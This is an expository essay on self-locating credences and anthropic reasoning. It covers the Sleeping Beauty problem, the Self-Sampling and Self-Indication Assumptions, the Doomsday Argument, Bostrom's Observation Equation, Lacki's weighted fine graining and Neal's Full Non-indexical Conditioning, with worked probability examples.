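# Self-locating credences as weights on credences about physical theories

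## What are self-locating credences, and which puzzles turn on them?

A self-locating credence is a degree of belief in a statement about one's own place in the world, such as "today is Monday" or "I am the 100-billionth human". Both cosmologists and philosophers who study rational belief are interested in these credences. Several well-known arguments start from a person's position among all observers and draw a conclusion about the size of the universe or the future of humanity. This is called anthropic reasoning, which *The Noonday argument* (Lacki 2023) describes as the attempt to learn about the cosmos from the fact that we exist where and when we do. People disagree sharply about whether such a fact can be evidence about physics and, if so, how strong that evidence is.

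### Credence and Bayes' theorem

A credence in a statement is a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Rational credences obey the rules of probability, so if exactly one of several rival theories must be true, the credences in them add up to 1.

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for changing credences when evidence arrives. Take the credence in each theory before the evidence (the prior) and multiply it by the probability that the evidence would turn up if that theory were true (the likelihood). Then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results again add up to 1. For a theory T and evidence D:

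P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) ÷ [the sum of P(T′) × P(D | T′) over all the rival theories T′, including T]

Suppose a friend has a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and you have credence 1/2 in each possibility. The friend tosses it and it lands heads. The likelihood of heads is 1 if the coin is two-headed and 1/2 if it is fair. Multiplying each likelihood by your prior credence of 1/2 gives 1/2 and 1/4, which sum to 3/4. Your credence that the coin is two-headed should rise to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. A second head would raise it to 4/5, and a single tail would reduce it to 0.

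The example also shows that a theory that allows many outcomes has to divide its probability among them, so each gets a small share. When an outcome occurs that a narrower theory also allows, the narrower theory usually gains credence. Much of the trouble in anthropic reasoning comes from applying this reasoning to the "outcome" of being one observer and not another.

### Physical and indexical propositions

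"A participant wakes on Monday" is a physical proposition. An observer outside the world with a complete record of its events could look up whether it is true. The observer could not look up "Today is Monday", because the record contains a Monday and a Tuesday, and nothing in the record marks either as today. Indexicals are words such as "today", "here" and "I", which pick out different things depending on who uses them and when. Propositions that need indexicals are indexical propositions.

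The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with the classic example, which comes from the philosopher John Perry. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have led the other shoppers to fix their own carts.

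David Lewis extended the point with a story about two gods who each know every physical fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. So self-location includes who one is, as well as place and date.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do not accept that these cases reveal a special kind of belief. They compare Perry to someone who knows that Clark Kent is making a mess but has not realised that Clark Kent is Superman, a familiar sort of ignorance that can be described without the word "I". The puzzles below assume only that a person can be sure of the physical facts and still unsure where, when or who they are, and can attach numbers to that uncertainty. This is a weaker assumption than Lewis's or Perry's full theories.

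The usual way to assign self-locating credences is to divide credence among centred worlds, each of which is a complete way the world might be, together with a marked individual and a marked time. Lewis thought that switching from ordinary possible worlds to centred ones would change very little in the theory of rational decision. Many philosophers came to disagree because of the next puzzle.

### Sleeping Beauty

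*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) brought the following problem to philosophers' attention. Researchers put a volunteer, Beauty, to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that erases her memory of it, so she cannot tell one waking from another. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

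One answer is 1/2, because Beauty already knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake whatever happened, so she seems to have learned nothing about the coin on waking. The rival answer is 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Elga defends 1/3 with an argument that does not depend on repeating the experiment. On waking, Beauty is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday.

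1. Suppose she learned that the coin had landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would feel exactly alike to her, and the same physical propositions would be true on both days, so she should give the two days equal credence. Tails-and-Monday is therefore as credible as tails-and-Tuesday.
2. Suppose instead she learned that it was Monday. The researchers have to wake her on Monday in any case, so they could put off the toss until Monday night. Her credence in heads would then be her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which is 1/2. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as credible as tails-and-Monday.
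3. All three situations are equally credible, and the three credences add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

This result is odd because Beauty's credence in heads, a physical proposition about a coin, drops from 1/2 to 1/3 even though waking rules out no possible world that she had left open on Sunday. Elga grants that in this sense she receives no new information. Tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday are two locations in a single possible world. Elga explains the drop by saying that her location has become relevant to how the coin landed. Her credence in heads is 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by her credence in each day. With credence 2/3 in Monday, that average is 1/3.

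Lewis replied in 2001 that only new relevant evidence can justify a change of credence, and that Beauty has none, so she should stay at 1/2. This commits him to saying that her credence in heads should rise to 2/3 if the researchers then tell her it is Monday, because that news was certain given heads and only 50 per cent likely given tails. The arithmetic is the same as for the two-headed coin. Many people find this result hard to accept, especially if the coin has not yet been tossed. Double halfers keep the credence at 1/2 both before and after the news, but to do so they must give up applying Bayes' theorem to "it is Monday" in the ordinary way.

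The dispute continues, though Ackermans (2026) reports in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that most published positions favour 1/3. Ackermans adds a new argument against Lewis, in which Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she has no information about the day or the coin, so each of the four combinations plausibly gets credence 1/4. When the researchers then wake her, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, the only combination in which they let her sleep on, and the three remaining possibilities are equally likely. A follower of Lewis can object that the original Beauty does not dream. Ackermans thinks this objection has a drawback, because it would make credences depend on something other than evidence.

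### Two assumptions about being an observer

Sleeping Beauty concerns one person at several times. Cosmologists face the same problem with many observers, and two principles dominate their discussion of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both principles their standard form in *Anthropic Bias* (2002).

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of a set of observers, called your reference class, counting only those who actually exist. Suppose the world consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells, one prisoner in each, and that ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should have credence 0.9 of being in a blue cell. If every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win. *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2003) notes that this reasoning doesn't require believing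 that a physical lottery put people in their places.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should take your existence as evidence for theories with more observers, in proportion to the number of observers. Its supporters use SIA to adjust the prior credence in each theory, then use the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) to supply the likelihood of being any particular observer.

The smallest case in which the two differ has one theory with a single observer, Small, and another with two observers, Large. Suppose that the theories are equally credible on physical grounds, and that if Large is true, its observers come into existence one after the other. You are an observer, and at first you do not know your position in the sequence.

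With SSA alone, your credence in Small starts at 1/2. You then learn that you are the first observer. This has probability 1 if Small is true and 1/2 if Large is true, so your credence in Small becomes (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

If you add SIA, you first multiply each prior by the number of observers. The ratio of Small to Large becomes 1 to 2, so your credence in Small starts at 1/3. When you learn that you are first, it becomes (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. The factor of 2 for Large from SIA cancels the factor of 1/2 from SSA, and the same happens for any number of observers.

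| Credence in Small | Before learning your position | After learning that you are first |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If Small corresponds to "heads" and being first corresponds to "it is Monday", the upper row gives Lewis's answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem and the lower row gives Elga's.

The choice of reference class often makes no difference to a credence. If polar bears occupied ten of the blue cells in the dungeon, a human prisoner's credence of being in a blue cell would be 80/90 whether or not bears belong to the class, because the prisoner already knows that he is not a bear. The choice matters when rival theories disagree about how many members the class has. In one variant of the one-or-two-observer case in *Anthropic Bias*, the second room holds a rock. Nobody could have turned out to be the rock, so finding yourself in the first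 room is no evidence either way, and SSA alone leaves your credence in Small at 1/2. If the second room holds a person instead, your credence in Small rises to 2/3. Less clear cases include gifted chimpanzees, Neanderthals, angels, and people who have never heard of the experiment. Someone has to decide whether each belongs to the class, and *Anthropic Bias* leaves the boundary open at that stage of its argument.

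### The Doomsday Argument and the Presumptuous Philosopher

Brandon Carter devised the Doomsday Argument and John Leslie developed it at length. Your birth rank is your position in the order of all humans ever born. Bostrom and Ćirković put it at roughly 70 billion, while Lacki uses a more recent count of 109 billion births so far. The argument applies SSA with all humans, past, present and future, as the reference class. A rank that low is much more probable if 200 billion humans will ever live than if 200 trillion will. The argument concludes that anyone who takes their birth rank into account should become more confident that humanity will end comparatively soon. This is the same kind of update as the step from 1/2 to 2/3 in the upper row of the table, with far larger numbers.

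Bostrom and Ćirković use the story of the Presumptuous Philosopher to argue against SIA. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which theoretical considerations favour equally. Both describe a finite universe, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother because, by SIA, the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely to be true. The philosopher is reasoning from the first column of the lower row, where credence in Small is 1/3 before any observation.

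### What to do with indexical credences

The positions on these puzzles differ in what they let an indexical proposition do to a physical one. Three broad options are open:

- Put physical and indexical propositions into one joint distribution and apply Bayes' theorem to the whole. The toy case then has three entries: Small-and-first, Large-and-first, and Large-and-second. SSA alone fills them with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and SIA makes it 1/3 each. Learning that you are first deletes the last entry, and the credence it held passes to the other two in proportion to their size.
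- Do without indexical evidence. In place of "I am the first observer", use the physical proposition that a first observer exists, or a full description of an observer with exactly these memories and perceptions. Small and Large both contain a first observer, so in the toy case that fact favours neither of them and credence in Small stays at 1/2.
- Keep indexical credences, but let them act only as weights. This is the proposal that Lacki calls Weighted Fine Graining (WFG). You evaluate the physical theories separately for each place you might occupy, as if you were sure of being there, and then average the results according to how confident you are of each place. News about your location changes the shares in that average and never counts directly for or against a theory.

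## Can a first-person fact count for or against a physical theory?

If one probability distribution covers both physical and indexical propositions, learning about your own place in the world can raise or lower your credence in a theory of physics. The main argument that science needs to update this way comes from cosmology. Bostrom (2002) argues in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that if the universe is large enough, astronomers cannot test their theories without first-person evidence.

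### A universe that contains every observation

In standard Big Bang cosmology, the universe is infinite if space is open or flat and has the simplest overall shape. An infinite universe contains infinitely many black holes. Black holes emit radiation at random, and each has a tiny chance of emitting a human brain in any given state, including one with false memories. With infinitely many black holes, the probability that at least one emits such a brain is 1. Bostrom calls brains that arise in this way freak observers. A Big World theory is one on which the universe is so large and random that every possible human observation very probably occurs.

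Suppose two Big World theories disagree about the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. T1 puts it at 2.7 kelvin and T2 at 3.1. Astronomers measure it and get 2.7. If their evidence is only that somebody observes 2.7 K, it doesn't favour either theory. That evidence has probability 1 on both, because even in a 3.1 K universe a few freak or deluded observers see a reading of 2.7. By Bayes' theorem, evidence favours a theory over its rival only if the theory makes the evidence more likely than the rival does. The same argument applies to every measurement in every science once we accept that we live in a Big World. Bostrom thinks this conclusion is absurd, so one of the steps must be wrong.

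Counting only accurate observations doesn't help. The random processes that produce brains also produce tables, thermometers and small laboratories, so every accurate observation of small and medium-sized things also occurs somewhere. Bostrom allows a possible exception for structures as large as superclusters of galaxies, but even with that exception, most of science would be untestable.

His solution is to describe the evidence more fully. Astronomers know that *they* observe 2.7 K, which is logically stronger than knowing that someone does, and a rational person uses all the relevant evidence. SSA then sets the likelihood of this evidence under each theory equal to the fraction of observers in the reference class who make the observation. Almost everyone who measures the radiation gets 2.7 K if T1 is true, and almost no one does if T2 is true, so the measurement strongly favours T1.

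Bostrom has a smaller example with the same structure. God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in separate rooms. If the coin lands heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. If it lands tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You look in a mirror and see a black beard. It was certain in advance that somebody would have a black beard, but the probability that *you* would have one is 2/3 given heads and 1/3 given tails, so your credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

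These probabilities describe what it is reasonable to believe, not a physical lottery. Bostrom compares SSA to the rule that if you know the chance of an event, your credence in it should match that chance. Under SSA, if you know what fraction of your reference class is in some position, your credence that you are in that position should equal that fraction until you learn more.

### The Observation Equation

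People can be unsure of the time as well as of who they are, so Bostrom later applied the idea to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life. Bostrom (2005) gives the rule as the Observation Equation:

P_α(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ [ P_α(w_σ) ÷ |Ω_α ∩ Ω(w_σ)| ], summed over every σ in Ω_h ∩ Ω_e

- α is the observer-moment doing the reasoning, and P_α gives its credences.
- h is the hypothesis and e is the evidence. Either may be indexical.
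- Ω_h and Ω_e are the sets of possible observer-moments for which h and e are true. The symbol ∩ means "the members that two sets share".
- σ is a possible observer-moment, w_σ is the possible world that contains it, and Ω(w_σ) is the set of all observer-moments in that world.
- Ω_α is α's reference class. The bars mean "the number of members", so the divisor is the number of observer-moments in w_σ that belong to α's reference class.
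- γ is a constant that makes the credences add up to 1.

In words, you find every possible observer-moment that fits both the hypothesis and the evidence. For each one, you divide your prior credence in its world by the number of members of your reference class in that world, then you add up the results and rescale. The division stops a world from gaining credence merely because it contains many observer-moments. Without it, the equation would build in SIA, which Bostrom rejects because of the Presumptuous Philosopher.

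To apply this to the background radiation, suppose that T1 and T2 are equally credible, and that on each theory the reference class has a million members. On T1, 999,999 of them read 2.7 K and one freak observer reads 3.1 K. On T2, 999,999 read 3.1 K and one freak observer reads 2.7 K. You read 2.7 K. Every possible observer-moment with that reading contributes 1/2 ÷ 1,000,000 to the sum. T1 has 999,999 of these contributions and T2 has one, so your credence in T1 should be 0.999999.

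The result depends on including people who got a different reading in your reference class. Suppose instead that the class contains only observer-moments that read 2.7 K, as you did. T1 then has 999,999 contributions of 1/2 ÷ 999,999, which add up to 1/2. T2 has one contribution of 1/2 ÷ 1, which is also 1/2, so the measurement does not change your credence in either theory. *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, proves more generally that if the class contains only observers you couldn't tell apart from yourself, your evidence cannot distinguish between theories on which at least one such observer exists.

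A reference class that is too wide causes a different problem. In Bostrom's Serpent's Advice example, Adam and Eve know that if Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. He argues that if she conceives, they will be the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable, so the risk of pregnancy must be less than one in a billion. If the reference class includes everyone who ever lives, the serpent's arithmetic is correct. Bostrom avoids the conclusion by putting the couple's early observer-moments in a different class from those of later people, who know how things turned out. He suspects that no rule picks out the right class in every case, and he compares the choice to that of a prior, on which reasonable people can also differ.

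The argument began with an infinite universe, but there the divisor in the equation may be infinite, which would leave the sum undefined. Bostrom suggests counting only the observer-moments within some distance of you and seeing what happens to the proportions as the distance grows, but they do not always approach a limit. For example, if someone sees red for one day, blue for two, red for four, blue for eight and so on forever, the proportion of red days keeps rising and falling without approaching a limit.

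Someone could accept the cosmological argument that "we observe 2.7 K" is evidence about the radiation, and still deny that "I was born early" is evidence about how many people will ever live. In the argument's worked example, as in the case of the beards, the rival theories agree about how many observers there are and differ only about what most of them see. The result also holds for almost any reference class wider than the narrowest. Neither is true of Adam and Eve's case, and *Observation Selection Theory* traces all the paradoxes to cases in which the rival theories disagree about the number of observers.

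### The claim that location is irrelevant

Many philosophers have been drawn to the view that someone who learns only self-locating information should never respond by changing a credence in a proposition that isn't self-locating, such as a physical theory. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, calls this the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. He illustrates its appeal with a woman who is at home alone in the dark, with the phone unplugged, watching a film she knows by heart. As the film goes on, she learns that time has passed but nothing else, so she seems to have no reason to change her mind about anything except the time.

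The word "only" matters because people who learn where they are in space or time usually learn a physical fact too. A passenger who learns mid-flight that it is 6 p.m. also learns that the flight lands after 6 p.m., and may reasonably become more confident that the flight includes dinner.

Titelbaum thinks the thesis is false, but it follows from a rule for changing credences that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern published in 2005, building on earlier work with Mark Tuttle. Under this rule, you first update your credences in the possible worlds, using only what you have learned about which world is actual. Then you divide each world's credence among the places in it where you might be. This second step cannot move credence between worlds. The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a similar rule in 2008.

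Self-locating beliefs need a special rule because ordinary Bayesian updating never lowers a credence of 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. At 11:30 you are certain that it is not yet noon, but half an hour later you should no longer believe it. The dispute is over how to repair the standard rule. Halpern and Meacham do so by setting credences in physical propositions first.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Halpern's rule keeps the credence in heads at 1/2 both when Beauty wakes and after she hears that it is Monday, which makes it a double-halfer view. Lewis also keeps the credence at 1/2 when she wakes, because he thinks she gains only the indexical information that today is Monday or Tuesday. But he raises it to 2/3 when she hears that it is Monday. As Titelbaum points out, this change responds to purely self-locating news, so Lewis's view violates the thesis as well.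 Elga and Lewis both allow a fact about the date to change Beauty's credence in heads, Elga when she wakes and Lewis at the announcement.

Titelbaum gives an argument that the change must come at the moment of waking. He compares Sunday night, Monday morning, and Monday after the announcement.

1. When Beauty hears that it is Monday, her credence in heads should become what it already was on the supposition that it is Monday. If the coin landed heads, it must be Monday, so this is her credence in heads divided by her credence in Monday. She was unsure of the day, so the divisor is less than 1 and her credence in heads goes up.
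2. On Sunday night, and again after the announcement, Beauty knows what day it is. She can replace "today" with the name of the day in everything she believes. Once she does this, she has learned nothing between these two times, so her credence in heads should be the same at both.
3. Her credence on Monday morning is therefore lower than it was on Sunday night.

Unlike Elga's argument, this one doesn't assume that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely given tails, or that Beauty should still trust the chances of a fair coin once she is awake. It does assume that Beauty may update on "it is Monday" in the ordinary way, which double halfers deny. Titelbaum grants that Halpern can reject the framework behind the argument. He also objects that Halpern's rule lets trivial events change Beauty's credence in heads. For example, if a fly buzzes into the room, and Beauty isn't sure that the same would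 happen on her other waking, her credence in heads drops below 1/2.

Bostrom's 2007 answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem is also 1/2 both before and after the announcement. So a philosopher can hold that cosmology needs first-person evidence and still agree with Halpern about the coin.

### Indexical facts as coordinates

Lacki argues that purely indexical facts cannot directly constrain theories about the physical world. An astronomer can measure positions from the Earth, the Sun or the centre of the galaxy, and the planets move in the same way whichever she picks. Lacki thinks that indexical statements can likewise be centred anywhere, and that the choice makes no difference to how the universe works.

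On this view, when the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, she learns the physical fact that a participant wakes on Monday and the indexical fact that she is that participant at that waking. The physical fact was certain however the coin landed. The indexical fact should change only her credences about where she is.

The comparison clarifies Lacki's position but doesn't prove it. Astronomers learn nothing by choosing their coordinates, whereas Beauty doesn't choose what day it is and learns something when she finds out. Bostrom can agree that recentring a description leaves the world unchanged, because his claim is about what a person should believe after discovering where the centre is. Lacki has two further reasons for his view. One is that SSA with a wide reference class can make people almost certain that they are the only conscious being, because if that were true, there would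 be nobody else they could have been. The other comes from separating three experiments that the usual story of Sleeping Beauty treats as one.

### Three versions of Sleeping Beauty

In all three versions, a Short run lasts only Monday and a Long run lasts Monday and Tuesday. You never remember an earlier waking. Lacki replaces the coin with an unknown process that involves no chance, so the credences express only ignorance.

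- **SB-A.** The researchers carry out a Short run and then a Long run, and you take part in both. You know everything about the world that matters. You are unsure only which of the three wakings this is.
- **SB-B.** The researchers carry out one run, and you have no idea whether it is Short or Long. You are unsure what the world is like and, if the run is Long, which day it is.
- **SB-C.** The researchers carry out one run, Short or Long, but in a Long run they wake you on only one of the two days, and you don't know how they choose it. You are unsure what the world is like, and this includes the physical question of which day a Long run would wake you.

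SB-A and SB-C have uncontroversial answers. In SB-A, one of the three wakings belongs to the Short run, so your credence that this is the Short run should be 1/3. If you learn that it is Monday, two wakings remain and your credence rises to 1/2. In SB-C, your credence in Short starts at 1/2, and the other half is divided equally between a Long run that wakes you on Monday and one that wakes you on Tuesday. If you learn that it is Monday, you rule out the Tuesday case, and your credence in Short becomes (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3.

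| Version | Credence in Short on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| SB-A | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SB-B | disputed | disputed |
| SB-C | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The row for SB-A contains Elga's answers to the original problem, and the row for SB-C contains Lewis's. Each pair of answers is right for some experiment, which helps explain why both have seemed obvious. The original problem is SB-B with a coin. Lacki argues that the Doomsday Argument has the same structure, because we know we live early in human history and want to know whether many later people will exist.

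Lacki thinks that neither SB-A nor SB-C is a safe guide to SB-B. In SB-A all three wakings happen and can be counted, but in SB-B there is no Tuesday waking to count if the run is Short. A credence of 1/3 would also bias you against a theory from the start, for no physical reason. In SB-C, "a participant wakes on Monday" might have been false if the run was Long, so finding it true is ordinary physical evidence for Short. In SB-B it is true whatever the length of the run. Anyone who knew the length could predict what a participant would observe on each day, so there would be nothing left to sample.

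Lacki makes the same point with galaxies. Suppose we know we live in the disc of the Milky Way. One theory is that intelligent life evolves only in the discs of galaxies, and another is that it evolves equally often in their central bulges. This corresponds to SB-B, and it resembles the questions astronomers ask about life elsewhere. In the counterpart of SB-A, we would already know that the bulge has inhabitants but be unsure where in the galaxy we live. In the counterpart of SB-C, which Lacki calls "frankly bizarre", the second theory would be that life evolves either in discs or in bulges but never in both, as if life in one place prevented it in the other.

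### Can the analogies be rescued?

A defender can reply that credences don't depend on a sampling process. Bostrom notes that the prisoners in the dungeon might have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe, placed there by laws of nature they don't know. He says their credence of 0.9 in blue would still be right. But all hundred prisoners exist, so the dungeon is a case like SB-A and doesn't settle how to assign credences when the number of people is uncertain.

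John Leslie's emerald example has the same limitation. Three people receive emeralds in one century, and five thousand in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know the date, you should bet on the later century at odds of 5,000 to 3. Leslie uses the example to support the kind of reasoning behind the Doomsday Argument. But both groups exist, and Lacki notes that one could equally read the example as support for SIA, which cancels that argument.

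Lacki doesn't think that repeating the experiment closes the gap between SB-A and SB-B for a single run. He agrees that your credence in being in a Short run should be close to 1/3 if the researchers carry out the experiment many times and every sequence of Short and Long runs is equally credible. Nearly all the long sequences contain about as many Short runs as Long ones, so about a third of the wakings belong to Short runs. The arithmetic supports him to the extent that the credence changes gradually. With one run it is 1/2. With two runs there are four sequences, in which the share of wakings that belong to Short runs is 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. The average is 5/12, and it moves towards 1/3 as the number of runs grows.

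Titelbaum's argument is a harder challenge because it doesn't use an analogy. It doesn't involve the chance of heads, so it applies to SB-B without modification, provided you had some credence in each length before you fell asleep. To resist it, Lacki has to say that you shouldn't update on "it is Monday" in the ordinary way.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, agrees that it matters whether one group exists or both, but thinks indexicals have nothing to do with it. Suppose a forest contains a pack of five wolves and a pack of ten. If you spot a wolf at random, the probability that it belongs to the larger pack is 2/3. Now suppose the forest contains only one pack, equally likely to have five wolves or ten, and someone is going to show you a wolf in either case. When you see it, your credence that the pack has ten wolves should stay at 1/2. Leslie's emeralds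 example also works as well with green balls from two heaps as it does with people. Burock concludes that observers are not special, and that the puzzles arise whenever nobody has specified how an item was selected.

Burock's wolf cases support Lacki's distinction between SB-A and SB-B, but not his reason for it, which is that indexical facts are fundamentally different from physical ones. Supporters of SIA also have a reply. The second case stipulates that you will see a wolf whatever the size of the pack, but they dispute that you were bound to exist whatever the size of the population.

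*Against Self-Location* (2024) reserves the term "pure self-locating credences" for credences about where you are within a single possible world, and counts a whole multiverse as one world. In other cases of uncertainty about location, the candidate locations belong to different possible worlds, and a specific physical process usually determines which one is yours. SB-C is one of these cases. The article also treats the double-halfer answer to Sleeping Beauty as a consequence of its main thesis.

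Two bloggers argued over the same step in 2026. One, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, defended self-locating evidence with a story about two clones, one in a dark bunker in California and one in Paris. A clone who knows all this should have credence 1/2 of being the one in California, although there is nothing left to learn about what the world is like. In *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence*, apeinthecoat102771 accepts the answer of 1/2 but denies that self-locating evidence is a special category. On this view, the clone faces two outcomes and has no evidence for either, as with any other unknown, and the answer would be the same if the other clone didn't exist. apeinthecoat102771 objects to extending the reasoning from an example that works to cases where it breaks the rules of probability. Both clones exist, as do all the wakings in SB-A, so agreeing about the clones doesn't settle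 what to say about SB-B.

Anyone who denies that first-person facts can count still has to explain how astronomers know that the background radiation is at 2.7 K and not 3.1 K. Lacki's explanation starts with the physical differences between real observers. An astronomer can replace "somebody observes 2.7 K" with the physical proposition that a particular person on a particular planet observes it. A theory that makes 2.7 K readings rare need not make that proposition probable.

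## Can a detailed physical description replace first-person evidence?

"Somebody observes 2.7 K" is weak evidence in a large universe partly because it leaves out nearly everything the astronomer knows. She also remembers her school, her colleagues and the fault she fixed in the receiver last week. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal argues that she should use all of it. Under his rule, Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), she updates on the physical proposition that someone exists with exactly her memories, but not on the further claim that she is that person.

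### Conditioning on everything you remember

Suppose researchers have recruited you for an experiment, and you think any number of subjects from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Each subject sits alone, tosses a coin three times and writes down the results. You write down heads, tails, tails.

If you update only on the fact that some subject recorded this sequence, your credence in 20 subjects rises from 0.05 to 0.069. Larger groups gain because they offer more chances for the sequence to occur, but the gain shrinks as groups grow, since in any large group somebody will probably record it. If you update instead on a full description of the subject, including your age, hair colour, and tastes in music and food, your credence in 20 subjects becomes 20/210, or 0.095. Hardly anyone fits that description, so doubling the size of the group almost exactly doubles the chance that it contains such a person.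 Neal points out that you would get the same figure from the first-person fact that the researchers recruited *you* from a fixed pool of candidates.

All his results depend on the approximation behind this example. If each of n observers has a tiny probability ε of having your memories, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is very close to nε when nε is much smaller than 1. FNC, which needs no reference class, therefore favours theories in proportion to the number of observers who might have had your memories. Combining SSA with SIA usually gives the same result, because the size of the reference class cancels out.

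### Beauty, the Prince and the sailor's child

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, FNC gives heads a probability of 1/3. Two real mornings always differ in some way. A fly might crawl up the wall on one and down it on the other, or Beauty's heart might beat a little faster on one of them. The exact experience she is having now had two chances to occur if the coin landed tails and only one if it landed heads, so it is twice as probable given tails.

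This answer requires plenty of detail. Suppose there are k equally likely things Beauty might notice on a morning, and the two mornings are independent. The probability that she notices a particular one of them on at least one waking is 1/k given heads and 2/k − 1/k² given tails, so her credence in heads should be 1 ÷ (3 − 1/k). That is 1/2 if k is 1, 2/5 if k is 2, and 0.334 if k is 100. FNC would therefore give the halfers' answer if the two mornings had to be exactly alike, as both Elga and David Lewis described them. Neal replies that perfect sameness is arguably impossible in principle. Still, it is odd for the answer to depend on details as trivial as flies, and Titelbaum objected to a similar dependence on trivial events in Halpern's rule.

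Neal's second argument for 1/3 uses a "companion", his term for another reasoner who shares all your information and so ought to agree with you. Beauty's companion is a Prince, who is given the same drug but is woken on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands. When he wakes, he sees that Beauty is awake too. This had probability 1/2 if the coin landed heads, since she is then awake on only one of his two mornings, and probability 1 if it landed tails. His credence in heads should therefore be 1/3. Beauty knows everything he knows, so it is hard to see why she should answer 1/2.

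A follower of Halpern could say that the Prince should stay at 1/2 as well, because he sees Beauty awake at least once however the coin lands. But if he found her asleep, he would know that the coin had landed heads. Looking at her could then raise his credence in heads but never lower it, which is not how evidence normally works. Followers of SSA have a different problem, because Beauty and the Prince disagree if each counts only their own wakings as the reference class. If they use one class that contains the wakings of both, they agree on 2/5, but that figure depends on how many companions there are.

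Neal's next case involves no memory loss. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports, and both women want a child with him. He tosses a coin to decide. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he has not read. You are his child and know all this, but you haven't seen the book either. Given heads, your mother had a 1/2 chance of having his child, and given tails she was certain to, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. If you then learn that your mother's city comes first, your birth was certain either way, and your credence should return to 1/2.

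These are Elga's two answers, and in this case they are hard to dispute. But a halfer can point out that the child can name his birth city without knowing where it comes in the book, while Beauty has no such name for today.

### Theories with more people in them

FNC blocks the Doomsday Argument. Suppose that either 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴ humans will ever live, that you give each total a credence of 1/2, and that your birth rank is 60 billion. Your memories include your rank, and exactly one person has that rank whichever total is correct. People born later can't have your memories, so their number makes no difference, and FNC rules out only totals below 60 billion. Both totals therefore keep their credence of 1/2, whereas SSA, with all humans as the reference class, would cut the credence of the larger total to about 0.001.

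The Presumptuous Philosopher is harder for Neal, because FNC also favours theories with more observers. He separates theories that disagree about the density of observers from theories that disagree about the size of the universe. His example of the first kind is Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets form only in a small region of the galaxy. Suppose the region makes up 5 per cent of the galaxy. Before anyone knows where the Sun is, the odds under FNC are 20 to 1 in favour of planets forming everywhere. If astronomers then find that the Sun is inside the region, the odds return to even, because no one on a planet outside it could remember that finding.

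To check this result, Neal imagines companion star-beings living in the atmospheres of all stars, with or without planets. Those in our Sun would count the Earth's existence against Marochnik until they learned where the Sun was, then return to even odds. Similarly, finding a fish in an acidic lake doesn't show whether the fish lives only in acidic lakes. SSA with only planet-dwellers in the reference class would instead favour Marochnik by 20 to 1 after the measurement. Adding the star-beings to the class restores agreement, but the conclusion about planets then depends on how many star-beings there are.

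Neal has no such support when theories disagree about size. If one theory has 10²⁴ galaxies and another has 10¹², FNC favours the larger by a trillion to one, and he grants that most people find this unreasonable. He replies that we have no sound basis for prior credences about matters such as the overall shape of space, so giving the two theories equal priors is arbitrary. This is a fair point about cosmology, but it doesn't answer Bostrom and Ćirković's story, which stipulates that theoretical considerations favour neither theory.

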